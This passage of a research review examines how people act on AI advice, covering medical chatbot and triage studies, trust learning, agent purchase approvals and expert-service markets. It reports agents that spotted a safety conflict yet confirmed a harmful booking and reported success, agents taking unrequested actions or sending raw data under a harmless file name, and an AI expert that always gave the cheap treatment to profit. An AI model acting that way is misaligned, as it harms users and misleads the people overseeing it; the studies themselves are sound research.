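Missing facts probably explain much of the first drop. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely, and in 16 of them the first message gave only part of the information the model needed. In seven of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. One person whose scenario described gallstones didn't say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

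Two other participants told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. Only one added that the headache had started suddenly. GPT-4o told that person to get emergency care and advised the other to lie down in a dark room, although both had been given the same scenario, a bleed around the brain. Asking the second person how the headache began would have revealed the missing detail. But the model also missed a warning sign in the second person's message, since a severe headache with a stiff neck can mean meningitis.

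Better questions would not have prevented the second drop, between the conversation and the final answer. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and 34.0% of these were right. Of the conditions in people's final answers, 38.7% were right, so people were barely able to pick out the good suggestions. A relevant condition reached the final answer about half as often as it came up in conversation. If that ratio had held, giving the model every fact would have raised the share of people naming a relevant condition to only about 48%, roughly the level that the reported odds imply for the control group.

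The participants were also acting, so they had no pain to describe and no reason to be frightened. A real patient might notice more or think less clearly.

The models date from 2024. According to OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026), OpenAI objected that an earlier study, apparently this one, used an older version of ChatGPT, and said it had since corrected some of the problems. That is plausible, but a newer model's higher exam scores wouldn't prove it, because in this experiment the models' scores on medical exam questions were largely unrelated to how well people did with their help.

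### A triage test that ruled out questions

Most tests of newer models have not included human users. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested a consumer health service that OpenAI had launched days earlier, in January 2026. Doctors wrote 60 case descriptions. Half gave only symptoms and history, and the other half also included findings such as laboratory results. The researchers varied details such as the patient's race and sex, and sometimes added a remark such as a friend's assurance that it was nothing serious. This produced 960 prompts, each entered in a new conversation. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department immediately.

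Of 64 answers about clear emergencies, 33 (51.6%) recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of seeking emergency care. This headline figure covers only two conditions, a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In another 128 answers about strokes, severe allergic reactions, meningitis and tears in the aorta, the service never recommended too little urgency. It was overcautious about minor complaints, recommending a doctor in 83 of 128 answers where staying at home would have been enough.

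Some of that caution was a sensible response to a missing fact. When the description of a sore throat included a negative test for strep, a bacterial infection, ChatGPT Health recommended staying at home all 16 times. Without the test result, it recommended seeing a doctor 13 times out of 16, often to check for strep. The study counts those 13 answers as errors because the patient was fine, but the service could not rule out strep without the test result. Across all the clear cases, accuracy was 77.9% with the additional findings and 54.6% without them.

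OpenAI replied that the test didn't reflect how people use ChatGPT Health. A spokesperson told reporters that the service is built for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, not for a single recommendation from a single prompt, according to Medical Economics' *ChatGPT Health missed half of medical emergencies in first independent safety test* (2026). The test prompt did rule out such questions, with the instruction "if you would normally ask clarifying questions, still choose the best TRIAGE option".

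The study's *Peer Review File* shows that one of the journal's reviewers had made a similar objection. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that their descriptions were complete and well organised, so the service was unlikely to do better with what real patients write. Both arguments have merit, because patients leave out facts but can also answer questions.

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the same 60 descriptions to six newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They changed the wording of the case and the form of the answer separately. The table covers the four descriptions on which the 51.6% figure is based.

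| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergencies rated too low |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One of four letters | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 35.4% |
| As a patient might write it | Free text | 50.0% |
| As a patient might write it | One of four letters | 20.8% |

The models scored much worse in free text, but every low rating in the third row came from an answer that recommended same-day care. Many of these answers were conditional. For ketoacidosis without laboratory results, the models told the patient to check her blood sugar and ketones now, to see someone that day, and to go to the emergency department if the readings were high or she couldn't test. The graders had only four levels and often scored this advice as "within 24 to 48 hours". A doctor reviewed two of the answers to the emergency cases and rated both as safe.

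Across all 60 descriptions, about 60% of the free-text answers made urgent care depend on something the model didn't know, and 37% asked the patient at least one question. So newer models often ask questions or give conditional answers when the prompt allows it. The triage study's headline figure is therefore a poor guide to how often patients would get dangerous advice.

But this doesn't show that OpenAI is right about conversations, because no patient replied to the models' questions. A woman with ketoacidosis may not have a meter, or may misread the instruction about high readings. Fraile Navarro and colleagues call for tests with patient replies written in advance, so that researchers can grade the advice a model gives after asking its questions. Such tests would show whether models ask for the right facts. Researchers would still need an experiment like Bean and colleagues' to find out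 whether patients supply those facts and then follow the right branch of the advice.

### A system that asks and orders tests

Microsoft built its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, to ask for missing information. Microsoft AI announced the results in October in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), alongside a paper in *Science*. The main test uses 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. According to an earlier paper on the system, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, the AI or doctor starts with a short summary and must request everything else from a "gatekeeper", a second model that reveals a finding only when asked for it.

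MAI-DxO has one language model play five doctors, according to 字母榜's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026). One keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses, and another picks up to three tests per round, favouring those that can distinguish between them. A third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. The other two watch costs and check the work.

In one case, a patient had been falling, bruising easily and losing teeth. GPT-5 on its own ordered a series of tests for nerve disorders and missed the cause. MAI-DxO connected the patient's bleeding gums with an earlier stomach bypass and a diet with little fruit, ordered a vitamin C test and diagnosed scurvy.

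The system found the expected diagnosis in 83% of the difficult cases, compared with 36% for general physicians who could consult reference materials. The 36% figure comes from IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), which notes that the comparison left out the specialists who usually handle such cases. On a separate set of more ordinary emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80%, about 1.7 times the doctors' accuracy.

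These results are good evidence that an AI system can work out which facts it needs. They can't show how patients would fare, because the gatekeeper has the case record and answers what it is asked, which makes it a far better source than most patients. A patient may forget when the pain began, misunderstand the question, or leave out the stomach bypass because it was years ago.

Tests with simulated patients can give misleading results. When Bean and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-4o playing the participants, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, compared with less than 34.5% for real people using the same chatbots. The simulation also failed to predict in which scenarios real people would have trouble identifying a condition.

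A correct diagnosis does not guarantee recovery, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish patient outcomes. Every case also had a diagnosis to find. Many people who see a doctor have nothing serious, and for them extra tests can do more harm than good. Microsoft plans a study with an American medical centre in which real patients will use the system.

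### How questions change what users check

Asking questions before giving advice may have a bigger drawback than the time they take to answer. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people used an AI assistant for everyday decisions such as buying a smart lock or planning a trip. Half answered two questions about their preferences before seeing a recommendation. Each person got three recommendations, two of which broke a requirement written beside them on the screen.

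The smart lock brief required installation within a week. The assistant asked whether the user wanted to install the lock herself or have someone do it. A faulty recommendation matched her choice but gave a delivery time of two weeks.

| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reviewing a recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted a correct recommendation unchanged | 61% | 76% |
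| Accepted a faulty recommendation unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who answered the questions were more satisfied and felt less need to double-check, although they didn't report more trust in the assistant. Few found the questions a burden. People were most likely to miss an error in a part of the decision that the assistant had asked about, accepting 60% of those faulty recommendations, compared with 43% when the error was elsewhere. They may have felt that the assistant had already dealt with that part, or they may have accepted the recommendation because it matched the choice they had just made. The experiment can't separate these two explanations.

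The participants had nothing to lose, and might have checked more carefully if their own money had been at stake. But the errors were also unusually easy to find. In a pilot with 21 people, six noticed a broken requirement but only one noticed a factual error, which is the kind of error a wrong visa rule would be. The researchers therefore used only broken requirements in the main experiment.

Zheng and colleagues also kept the number of faulty recommendations the same in both groups, so their experiment measures the harm questions do but not the errors they can prevent. At the acceptance rates they found, questions would have to reduce the share of faulty answers by a quarter to keep the number of accepted errors from rising. A developer can make up for some of the lost attention by having software recheck the requirements in the parts the AI asked about. The answer can also state what the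 questions settled and what they left open, for example "This is the rule for the passport you gave me. I haven't confirmed that it is still in force."

In the visa example, asking the traveller about her passport easily meets that standard because it prevents every error. Asking whether she prefers a morning flight doesn't help her avoid any errors and may make her less likely to read the embassy's page.

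## Why people act on wrong advice and seldom learn from it

Experiments suggest that having money at stake makes people only slightly more careful, and that they learn from an AI's mistakes mainly when they hear about them right away. So a developer probably can't count on people with a lot to lose to read the embassy's page however the chatbot words its answer, or on one bad experience to teach the rest.

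### Ten cents a question

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always say that they didn't know. The researchers chose details that online text rarely mentions and a model, Step 3.5 Flash, that almost always got them wrong, so sensible trust in a good adviser could not explain a drop in "I don't know" answers.

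In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 6%. When the experiment was repeated, the figures were 44% and 3%. The other three experiments added a financial incentive for half the participants, who gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining.

| Experiment | Money at stake | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Right, without AI | Right, with AI |
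|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment rule explained once | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Reminder before every question | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Reminders, and AI advice shown automatically | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Money made people with AI somewhat more careful. With reminders, they declined 8% of the questions instead of 2%, and got 16% right instead of 11%. They also asked the AI for advice on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3. Asking less often can't fully explain the better answers, because accuracy also rose when the advice appeared automatically, so people must have overruled it more often.

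In the experiment with reminders, the average person with AI would still have lost about 36 cents over the six questions, compared with about 3 cents without it. People with AI also got fewer questions right, so some gave up answers they would have got right on their own, as well as guessing where they would otherwise have declined to answer.

Their confidence helps to explain this. When nothing was at stake, people rated their confidence in their answers at an average of 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it. With money at stake, the averages were 38 and 74. The gain and the loss were equal, so the action threshold was 50%, and someone who was 74% sure had good reason to answer. People's main mistake was to believe the AI. A bigger penalty can make people demand more certainty before they act, or look for a better source, but it doesn't correct a mistaken belief.

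The experiments can't show how often people would do that with $1,200 at risk, because participants could lose at most 60 cents, though that was more than the £0.30 base payment. Marcoccia and colleagues also didn't record whether people who overruled the AI had checked another source, which would be the best response to a visa answer. The lawyers who skipped two-minute lookups had much more at stake, but court records don't include the lawyers who did the lookups.

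The advice was also unusually bad. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash often answered the same questions correctly, though all three failed on the hardest one. If a model is usually right, answering more questions with its help is often an improvement. The experiments don't show whether advice from such a model would reduce "I don't know" answers by as much.

### Learning from immediate results

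People can learn how far to trust an AI if they find out immediately whether each answer was right. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested this with 200 people over 50 trials each. In each trial, participants watched coloured dots move for one second, then saw which colour the AI rated as more numerous and how confident it was. They judged whether the AI was right and immediately learned the result. The numbers of dots were equal, so participants had only the AI's confidence to go by.

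The AI was right half the time, and its confidence followed one of four patterns.

| AI's confidence | Best rule for a participant | Correct judgements, first ten trials | Correct judgements, last ten trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Accept answers above 50% | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | Accept answers above 75% | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | Accept answers above 25% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | Accept answers below 50% | 42% | 69% |

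People with the overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong answers in the first ten trials and 19% in the last ten. Learning that higher confidence meant a worse answer was much harder than learning to mark an AI's confidence up or down. By the researchers' standard, 44% of the people in the group with this reversed pattern never learned their AI's pattern, compared with less than 15% in each of the other groups.

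Li and Steyvers explain the improvement with the Rescorla–Wagner rule, a standard account of learning from surprise. A person has some baseline trust in the AI, b. From that and the AI's stated confidence, she forms an expectation v, the probability that the answer is right. She then learns the result g, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and adjusts her trust:

new b = old b + α(g − v).

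The learning rate α sets how strongly she reacts. If she was nearly sure the answer was right, her trust hardly changes when it is right and drops sharply when it is wrong. She adjusts the weight she gives the AI's confidence in a similar way.

The researchers' estimates imply that people who saw the overconfident AI's answers initially thought an answer stated with 80% confidence had about an 80% chance of being right. One wrong answer at that confidence would lower their estimate to roughly 72%. After 50 trials, they thought an answer stated with 50% confidence had only about a 13% chance of being right.

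The conditions were close to ideal for learning. Half the answers were wrong, so each person saw about 25 errors, and each error cost at most a one-cent bonus. The AI's confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones so well that a perfect learner could have judged 97% of the answers correctly. The models discussed earlier give much weaker signals of whether an answer is right.

### Late, rare and missing outcomes

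These results suggest that late verification may make it hard for people to correct their trust in advice, because they do so by comparing what they expected with what happened. A traveller who asks a chatbot for advice learns what happened weeks later, gets only a few such results a year, and often gets none for advice she didn't follow. Her trust is therefore likely to stay close to where it started, even if that was too high. The evidence is much stronger for some parts of this argument than for others.

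The strongest evidence concerns people who get no results. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), students discussed five reasoning questions with GPT-4.5, which was instructed to argue for a given answer. In one experiment, the model was either right in all of the first four conversations or wrong in all of them. In the fifth, it always argued against the right answer, which the student had been about 95% sure of. The table shows how many of the 203 students in these conversations gave up the right answer.

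| | AI right four times before | AI wrong four times before |
|---|---|---|
| Students learned the right answer each time | 67% | 21% |
| Students never learned it | 38% | 48% |

Students who did not see results resisted some of the false arguments, but this didn't make them warier of the next answer. In the earlier conversations, when the AI disagreed with them, it won them over 81% of the time if it was right and 48% if it was wrong. Four wrong answers in a row did not make it any less persuasive (the difference between 38% and 48% was not statistically significant).

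Seeing results also did harm when the AI had been right. Students who had seen it proved right four times gave up their own correct answer 67% of the time, compared with 38% for those who had seen no results. A traveller might similarly come to trust an AI for its restaurant tips, which she can judge the same evening, and then rely on it for visa advice. The experiment didn't test whether trust carries over from one topic to another.

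An ordinary chatbot isn't instructed to defend false answers, and its users can look things up, which these students were told not to do. But other work also finds that people judge advice poorly when they don't see the results. In *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy*, participants without feedback showed no consistent preference between an accurate adviser and one that tended to agree with them. With feedback, participants chose the accurate adviser about 83% of the time.

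People who can't check a model's accuracy may judge it by whether it agrees with them. In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021), participants used a model to help predict whether people at a speed-dating event would want to meet again. When they had no information about the model's accuracy, they relied on it more if it had agreed with them on cases they felt sure about. This is reasonable for people whose confident judgements are usually right, but a traveller who wrongly believes that her passport gets her into every country would trust a chatbot more for repeating her mistake.

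There is less evidence about delay. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, studied 26 people playing a naval battle game with two AI advisers, one for attack and one for defence. Players divided five aircraft between the two tasks over about seven minutes and then saw a final score. The timing of the defence affected the score most, but after a bad game, players often changed when they attacked and kept the same defence.

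This shows how hard it can be to trace a bad outcome to the advice that caused it. If officers turn a traveller away, she may not know whether the chatbot got the rule wrong, the rule changed after she asked, or she left out a stopover. But Parakh and Feigh's game doesn't show that delay causes this confusion, because no comparison group got immediate results. Players could also follow the score during the game, and the longest delay was a few minutes.

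The traveller rarely sees outcomes. If she takes two trips a year, she would need 25 years to collect the 50 results that Li and Steyvers' participants got in about nine minutes. If the chatbot gets 10% of its visa answers wrong, there is a 53% chance that she will have met no error after six trips, and under the learning rule each success will have raised her trust a little. The first error could then cost her $1,200, and by that time the company may well have replaced the model.

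*Why So Cynical?* tested how missing outcomes affect trust in people, rather than in AI. Participants watched short videos of strangers and decided whether to trust each one in an economic game. They tended to underestimate how trustworthy the strangers were, but those who learned how every stranger would have behaved did so less than those who learned this only about the strangers they trusted. *Constructivist Coding*, however, found that learning from selective feedback did not impair people's decisions. They seemed to fill in the missing outcomes from what they knew about the task.

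Neither study involved AI, and missing outcomes don't explain excessive trust well. They mostly keep distrust in place, because someone who ignores a chatbot never finds out how often it was right. Someone who follows all its advice will learn of its errors whenever they come to light. The main exception is a false warning that leads the traveller to cancel her trip, since she never finds out it was false.

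There is good evidence that people who don't see results fail to correct their trust, but the wider argument about late verification is untested because none of these experiments compared a result that came weeks later with an immediate one. Li and Steyvers expect delay to make learning harder, which seems likely. A direct test would give four groups the same AI answers. One group would see the results at once, one after a month, one only for the advice it followed, and one never. Researchers could then measure how much each group relied on new answers.

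Researchers have rarely studied even immediate feedback. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined 74 studies of people working with AI. In only 10 were any participants told the outcomes, and none compared people who were told with people who weren't. When the AI gave explanations, people working with it tended to do better, relative to the better of human or AI alone, if they were also told the outcomes. The studies differed in many other ways, so being told the outcomes may not have been the reason.

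*Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) varied feedback and found that it increased people's reliance on the AI's predictions more reliably than making the model easier to interpret did. We should therefore not expect feedback to make people more cautious in general. Ideally, it would make them rely more on a good model and less on a bad one.

### Learning from other people's outcomes

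If the traveller reads the embassy's page before each trip, she learns within minutes whether the chatbot was right, in time to act on it. But this check gives her only two results a year, so she also needs to learn from other people's.

Publishing the chatbot's track record could help, because people do use such figures. In their second experiment, Lu and Yin told participants after 20 of the 30 cases that the model had been right on either 50% or 80% of them. From then on, participants' reliance on the model depended mostly on this figure, and how often the model had agreed with them earlier no longer made much difference. A published figure would help the traveller who wrongly trusts her passport, although it could also lead people to overlook useful signs in their own experience.

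A single figure would not be enough for visa questions, because some are harder than others. Suppose an auditor checks 600 visa answers that a chatbot gave with at least 90% confidence.

| Kind of trip | Answers checked | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, under 30 days | 400 | 98% |
| With a stopover | 200 | 84% |
| All | 600 | 93% |

A user who needs answers that are at least 95% likely to be right would reject all of them if she saw only the overall figure. With the breakdown, she can act on answers about short direct trips and check those about stopovers. The traveller with a $20 check and a $1,200 trip should still check both kinds, since even 98% is just below the 98.3% she needs to skip the check.

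Each category needs roughly 200 checked answers before the figures mean much. The record should also give the model version and the dates of the answers, because a new model or a new entry rule can make the record obsolete. The company gains from a high score, so someone outside it should choose the answers at random and include ones nobody acted on.

A good record can also make the remaining errors more convincing. In another experiment by Jones and colleagues, GPT-5 argued against people's own answers and was wrong about half the time. It persuaded 90% of people after four right answers, but only 55% after two right and two wrong. A published record might have a similar effect, so it should describe the errors as well as count them. For stopovers, it could state that 32 of the 200 answers were wrong and that most of those overlooked a transit visa, so that users would know to check whether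 they need one.

A company can also pool its users' outcomes by asking travellers after each trip whether officers let them in. If 10% of the chatbot's answers are wrong, someone who travels twice a year gets a wrong one about once in five years. But if 1,000 people a month travel on its answers without checking them, about 100 of them will have a wrong one. The first people to travel after a rule changes would still learn of the error at the border. But many others with the same wrong answer would not have left yet, and the company could warn them in time to get a visa.

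The company should use these reports to find wrong answers, not to measure accuracy, because people who had trouble are probably more likely to reply, and people who cancelled have no border crossing to report. It is uncertain how well any of this would work, since Lu and Yin tested only an overall accuracy figure, not a breakdown or pooled reports.

A clinic could record how well patients walk a year after having knee surgery on a chatbot's recommendation. But the woman with the bad knee could learn little from those records about whether to have the operation unless the clinic also followed similar patients who did exercises instead.

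## Making a wrong answer cheaper with reversible steps and liability

A user who can't make an answer more reliable can still reduce her loss if it is wrong, either by choosing a step she can reverse or by getting someone else to agree to bear the loss. A smaller loss lowers the action threshold, so she can act on answers that she would otherwise have to check or ignore.

### Paying to keep a choice open

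In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether a government should develop a stretch of wilderness whose future value was uncertain. The government could preserve the land and still build on it later, but it couldn't restore the land after building. If it expects to learn more about the land's value, building at once gives up the chance to use what it learns. Arrow and Fisher showed that this loss counts against building even for someone who cares only about average results, not risk. They called the advantage of waiting "quasi-option value".

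The same reasoning applies to the $1,200 trip. Suppose the traveller can pay $100 more for a refundable fare, and the airline keeps only that $100 if she cancels. She books, asks the consulate about the visa rule, and cancels if the chatbot was wrong. She now gains $300 if the answer is right and loses $100 if it is wrong, so her action threshold falls from 75% to 100 / (300 + 100), or 25%.

The refundable fare is the better buy when

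300p − 100(1 − p) > 400p − 1,200(1 − p),

which means p < 1,100 / 1,200, or about 91.7%.

| Probability that the answer is right | Non-refundable fare | Refundable fare | $20 check, then the cheaper fare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −$880 | −$20 | $60 |
| 50% | −$400 | $100 | $180 |
| 75% | $0 | $200 | $280 |
| 90% | $240 | $260 | $340 |
| 95% | $320 | $280 | $360 |

The refundable fare is worth as much as a perfect check that costs $100. If she can get a definite answer for $20 before she pays, she should do that and buy the cheaper fare, which leaves her $80 better off however confident she is. The refundable fare is more useful when the check is slow. If the consulate takes three weeks to reply and the fare would rise by $350 in that time, booking the refundable fare now is better than waiting if she is more than about 29% sure.

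A refund helps only if she learns of the mistake while she can still cancel. If she would discover half of all wrong answers only at the border, after using the ticket, her threshold for the refundable fare rises from 25% to 70%. She should therefore note the refund deadline and get the consulate's reply before it. Many airlines also let passengers cancel for free within 24 hours of booking, which gives her time to read the embassy's page.

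### Pilot orders, trial treatments and drafts

An organisation can do something similar with a pilot order. Suppose it would gain $40,000 from buying 200 tablet computers if they suit its staff and lose $60,000 if they don't. It should place the full order only if it is more than 60% sure of the advice to buy. If it buys ten first, it risks only $3,000, though the delay reduces the possible gain by perhaps $2,000. The pilot is then worth running if the organisation is more than about 7% sure of the advice, and it is better than an immediate full order unless the organisation is more than about 97% sure. But a two-month pilot won't reveal a battery that fails in its second year.

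The woman with the bad knee could try three months of exercises before she decides on surgery. If her knee improves, she won't know whether the exercises helped, but she may no longer want the operation. If it doesn't, she can still have surgery, though she will have had three more months of pain. If she had the operation first, she couldn't undo it and try the exercises instead.

For a lawyer, the reversible step is a draft. A false citation that a colleague finds the day before filing takes an hour to fix, but after filing, a court may fine the lawyer for it. Even then, in American federal courts, an opponent must generally give the lawyer 21 days to withdraw or correct the document before asking for sanctions under Rule 11, although a judge can still act without a request.

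Some decisions can't be tested safely with a smaller step first. A surgeon can't remove part of an appendix to see whether it helps, and even a small dose of a drug can be dangerous to someone with a severe allergy. Doing nothing can also be irreversible. A man who stays at home because a chatbot calls his chest pain a strained muscle may die of an untreated heart attack.

### What a purchasing agent asks before it pays

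An AI agent that makes purchases or bookings can act on a wrong answer before its user sees it. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) cites a survey of 25,590 people in which 74% would delegate routine shopping tasks, but only about one in ten would let an agent complete a purchase on its own. The paper argues that a strong recommendation isn't enough to justify buying without asking, and that the decision should also depend on the price, the evidence about the product and whether the purchase can be reversed.

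OpenAI's personal agents, Dots, pay through a feature called ChatGPT Wallet. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) promises a security check for every purchase. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*, the user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves with something like Face ID or a fingerprint, and each approval creates a record of what the user allowed. Wallet began in November with American subscribers to the expensive Pro plan. OpenAI extended it to the cheaper Plus plan on 2 December, according to Ortiz (2026) in *Dots opens up*. OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* explains that, for other tasks, users choose what their agent may do on its own and can pause it at any time.

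This protects the traveller well against a purchase she didn't want, but much less against one she wanted for a mistaken reason. The items, the total and the card can all be correct even if she lacks a visa she needs. Wallet keeps the card's protections for eligible disputes, such as a defective item, but sellers still control returns. A bank probably wouldn't treat a flight that left on time as defective, and the record of her approval might count against her.

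OpenAI expects users to hand over whole purchases eventually. Steele (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, quotes its plan for advance approval within "spending limits, purchase categories, or time periods". A limit on price would be the wrong limit for the traveller. If she set it at $1,250, her agent could buy the non-refundable fare on its own but not the refundable one. A limit of $150 on the commitment, the money she couldn't get back, would let the agent buy the refundable fare and make it ask about the other. (Some sellers may settle the question for her. According to Constantin, United Airlines plans to block agents from booking tickets.)

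### Whether people read the prompts

Approval prompts offer less protection when people click "allow" without reading, as programmers who use AI agents often do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents' handling of files. In 80 of them, users had switched off approval prompts, some because they would otherwise have faced hundreds in a session. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue, so a company shouldn't treat it as permission to stop asking.

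But fatigue is only part of the problem. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people with no software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or denied each action. Another first set rules by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

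| Action beyond the task | Approved when asked about every action | Approved when a rule said "ask" |
|---|---|---|
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 61% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 59% |
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 100% |
| All seven actions | 40% | 67% |

People with rules saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, yet they approved more of the unrequested actions. They chose "ask" for 81% of their rules, which put off most decisions until the agent was already waiting. People also weren't much stricter about permanent deletion than about cheap insurance, but they had no real money or files at stake, and some may have thought the insurance was a good idea. The two groups' approval rates are not strictly comparable either, because "never" rules removed some prompts from the group with rules. Still, the result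 gives little support to the idea that fewer prompts alone make people careful.

The information in the prompt seems to matter more. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues tested prompts on actions that look harmless on their own. In one case, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called "report.csv", which it has filled with raw invoices. The recipient and the file name both look fine, so the user can spot the problem only if she knows what the file contains.

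The experiment divided 80 volunteers among four kinds of prompt, and half of the requests they saw were unsafe.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| The action, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
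| The same facts, with a statement of their combined effect | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. The gap between the last two rows could be due to chance, and Hossain and colleagues describe their analysis as exploratory. Real users would also see far fewer unsafe requests and might be less alert. But someone who still approves a quarter of unsafe requests after reading an excellent prompt also needs other protection. When the researchers used software to block forbidden actions, the share of unsafe effects that one agent carried out fell from 43.3% to 5.0%.

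The agent may have noticed the problem and failed to mention it. *SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on ordinary office tasks that ended in one irreversible confirmation. In one task, a colleague asks the agent to book a spa session for a client. The client's record says she is pregnant and should avoid water above 38°C, while a different page lists the hot tub at 40°C. Models from DeepSeek, Qwen, GLM and Kimi confirmed such bookings in 17.5% to 91.6% of runs. Some noted the conflict in their reasoning, confirmed anyway and reported success. Claude and GPT models confirmed such bookings in at most 3.6% of runs, though three of the five versions tested also left much of the harmless work undone.

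The agents did much better when the user's instruction stated the danger. So a traveller should probably write "buy only a refundable fare until I confirm the visa" in her request, instead of hoping the agent will combine facts from several websites.

The timing of a confirmation pause also affects how much time it saves. *When Should Users Check?* calculated where an agent should pause so that users would spend the least time on a task, including the time to confirm, find mistakes and redo the work. In a test with 48 people, pauses at these points made tasks 13.5% faster than a single review at the end, and 81% of people preferred them. The pauses saved about 29% of the time when the mistake came early but added 4.5% when it came late. The calculation counts lost time as the only harm from an error, and the paper suggests compulsory pauses before high-stakes actions, however accurate the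 agent is.

An AI travel agent built on this evidence would search, compare and hold fares without interrupting the traveller. It would ask for approval just before spending money the traveller couldn't recover, and say what could happen: "This fare is non-refundable. I haven't confirmed that your passport lets you enter the country. If it doesn't, you'll lose $1,200." Few products seem to adjust their prompts to the risk this way. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveyed approval designs in May and found no production system that did.

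### Why liability kept a market open

A user can also worry less about a wrong answer if the supplier must compensate them for the loss. The supplier then has a reason to check the answer, and can often do so with less work per user. For example, a company that looks up a visa rule once can use the result for thousands of travellers.

Erlei tested how such a rule affects markets for expert services. In each market, four experts competed for four customers. Every customer had a problem that was equally likely to be big or small, and only the expert could tell which. A cheap treatment cost the expert 2 points and solved a small problem, while an expensive one cost 6 and solved either. A customer whose problem was solved earned 10 points minus the price. A customer who saw no expert kept 1.6 points. Experts set their prices first, then customers chose an expert and had to accept whatever treatment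 and price that expert decided on.

The experiments compared three regimes. Under the first, experts could do as they liked, including charging for the expensive treatment and giving the cheap one. Under verifiability, customers could see which treatment they got, so experts had to charge for the one they gave. Under liability, experts had to solve the customer's problem but could still overcharge. Verifiability is much weaker than an advance check, because a customer who sees that she got the cheap treatment still doesn't know whether she needed the expensive one.

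Erlei ran the markets with human experts and with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an AI model told to maximise its own earnings. In simulations, the same model also played the customers.

| Regime | Human experts and customers: share of possible gains achieved | AI experts, human customers: share of possible gains achieved | AI on both sides: customers who saw an expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 61% | 37% | 0% |
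| Verifiability | 65% | 39% | 0% |
| Liability | 84% | 84% | 100% |

The AI's prices show why verifiability helped so little. Under that rule, it charged human customers 4 points for the cheap treatment and 7 for the expensive one. It made 2 points on the cheap treatment and 1 on the expensive one, so it always gave the cheap one. A customer then paid 4 points for a 50% chance of a solution worth 10, which left her with 1 point on average, less than the 1.6 she could get by staying away. Under liability, the AI charged 8 points. That was a poor deal, but her problem was certain to be solved and she kept 2 points, without having to work out the AI's motives from its prices.

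Fairer-looking prices didn't solve the problem. When its prompt included data from human markets, the AI charged 4 and 8 points for the two treatments under verifiability, so it earned the same from either. The share of people who approached it rose to 67%, about the same as for human experts, but it still gave all of them the cheap treatment.

Under liability, customers and experts didn't share the gains evenly. With human experts, customers in each market earned about 10 points in total and experts about 5. With AI experts, customers earned about 8 and experts about 12. Even when a rule guarantees the result, the supplier may still be able to charge a high price for it.

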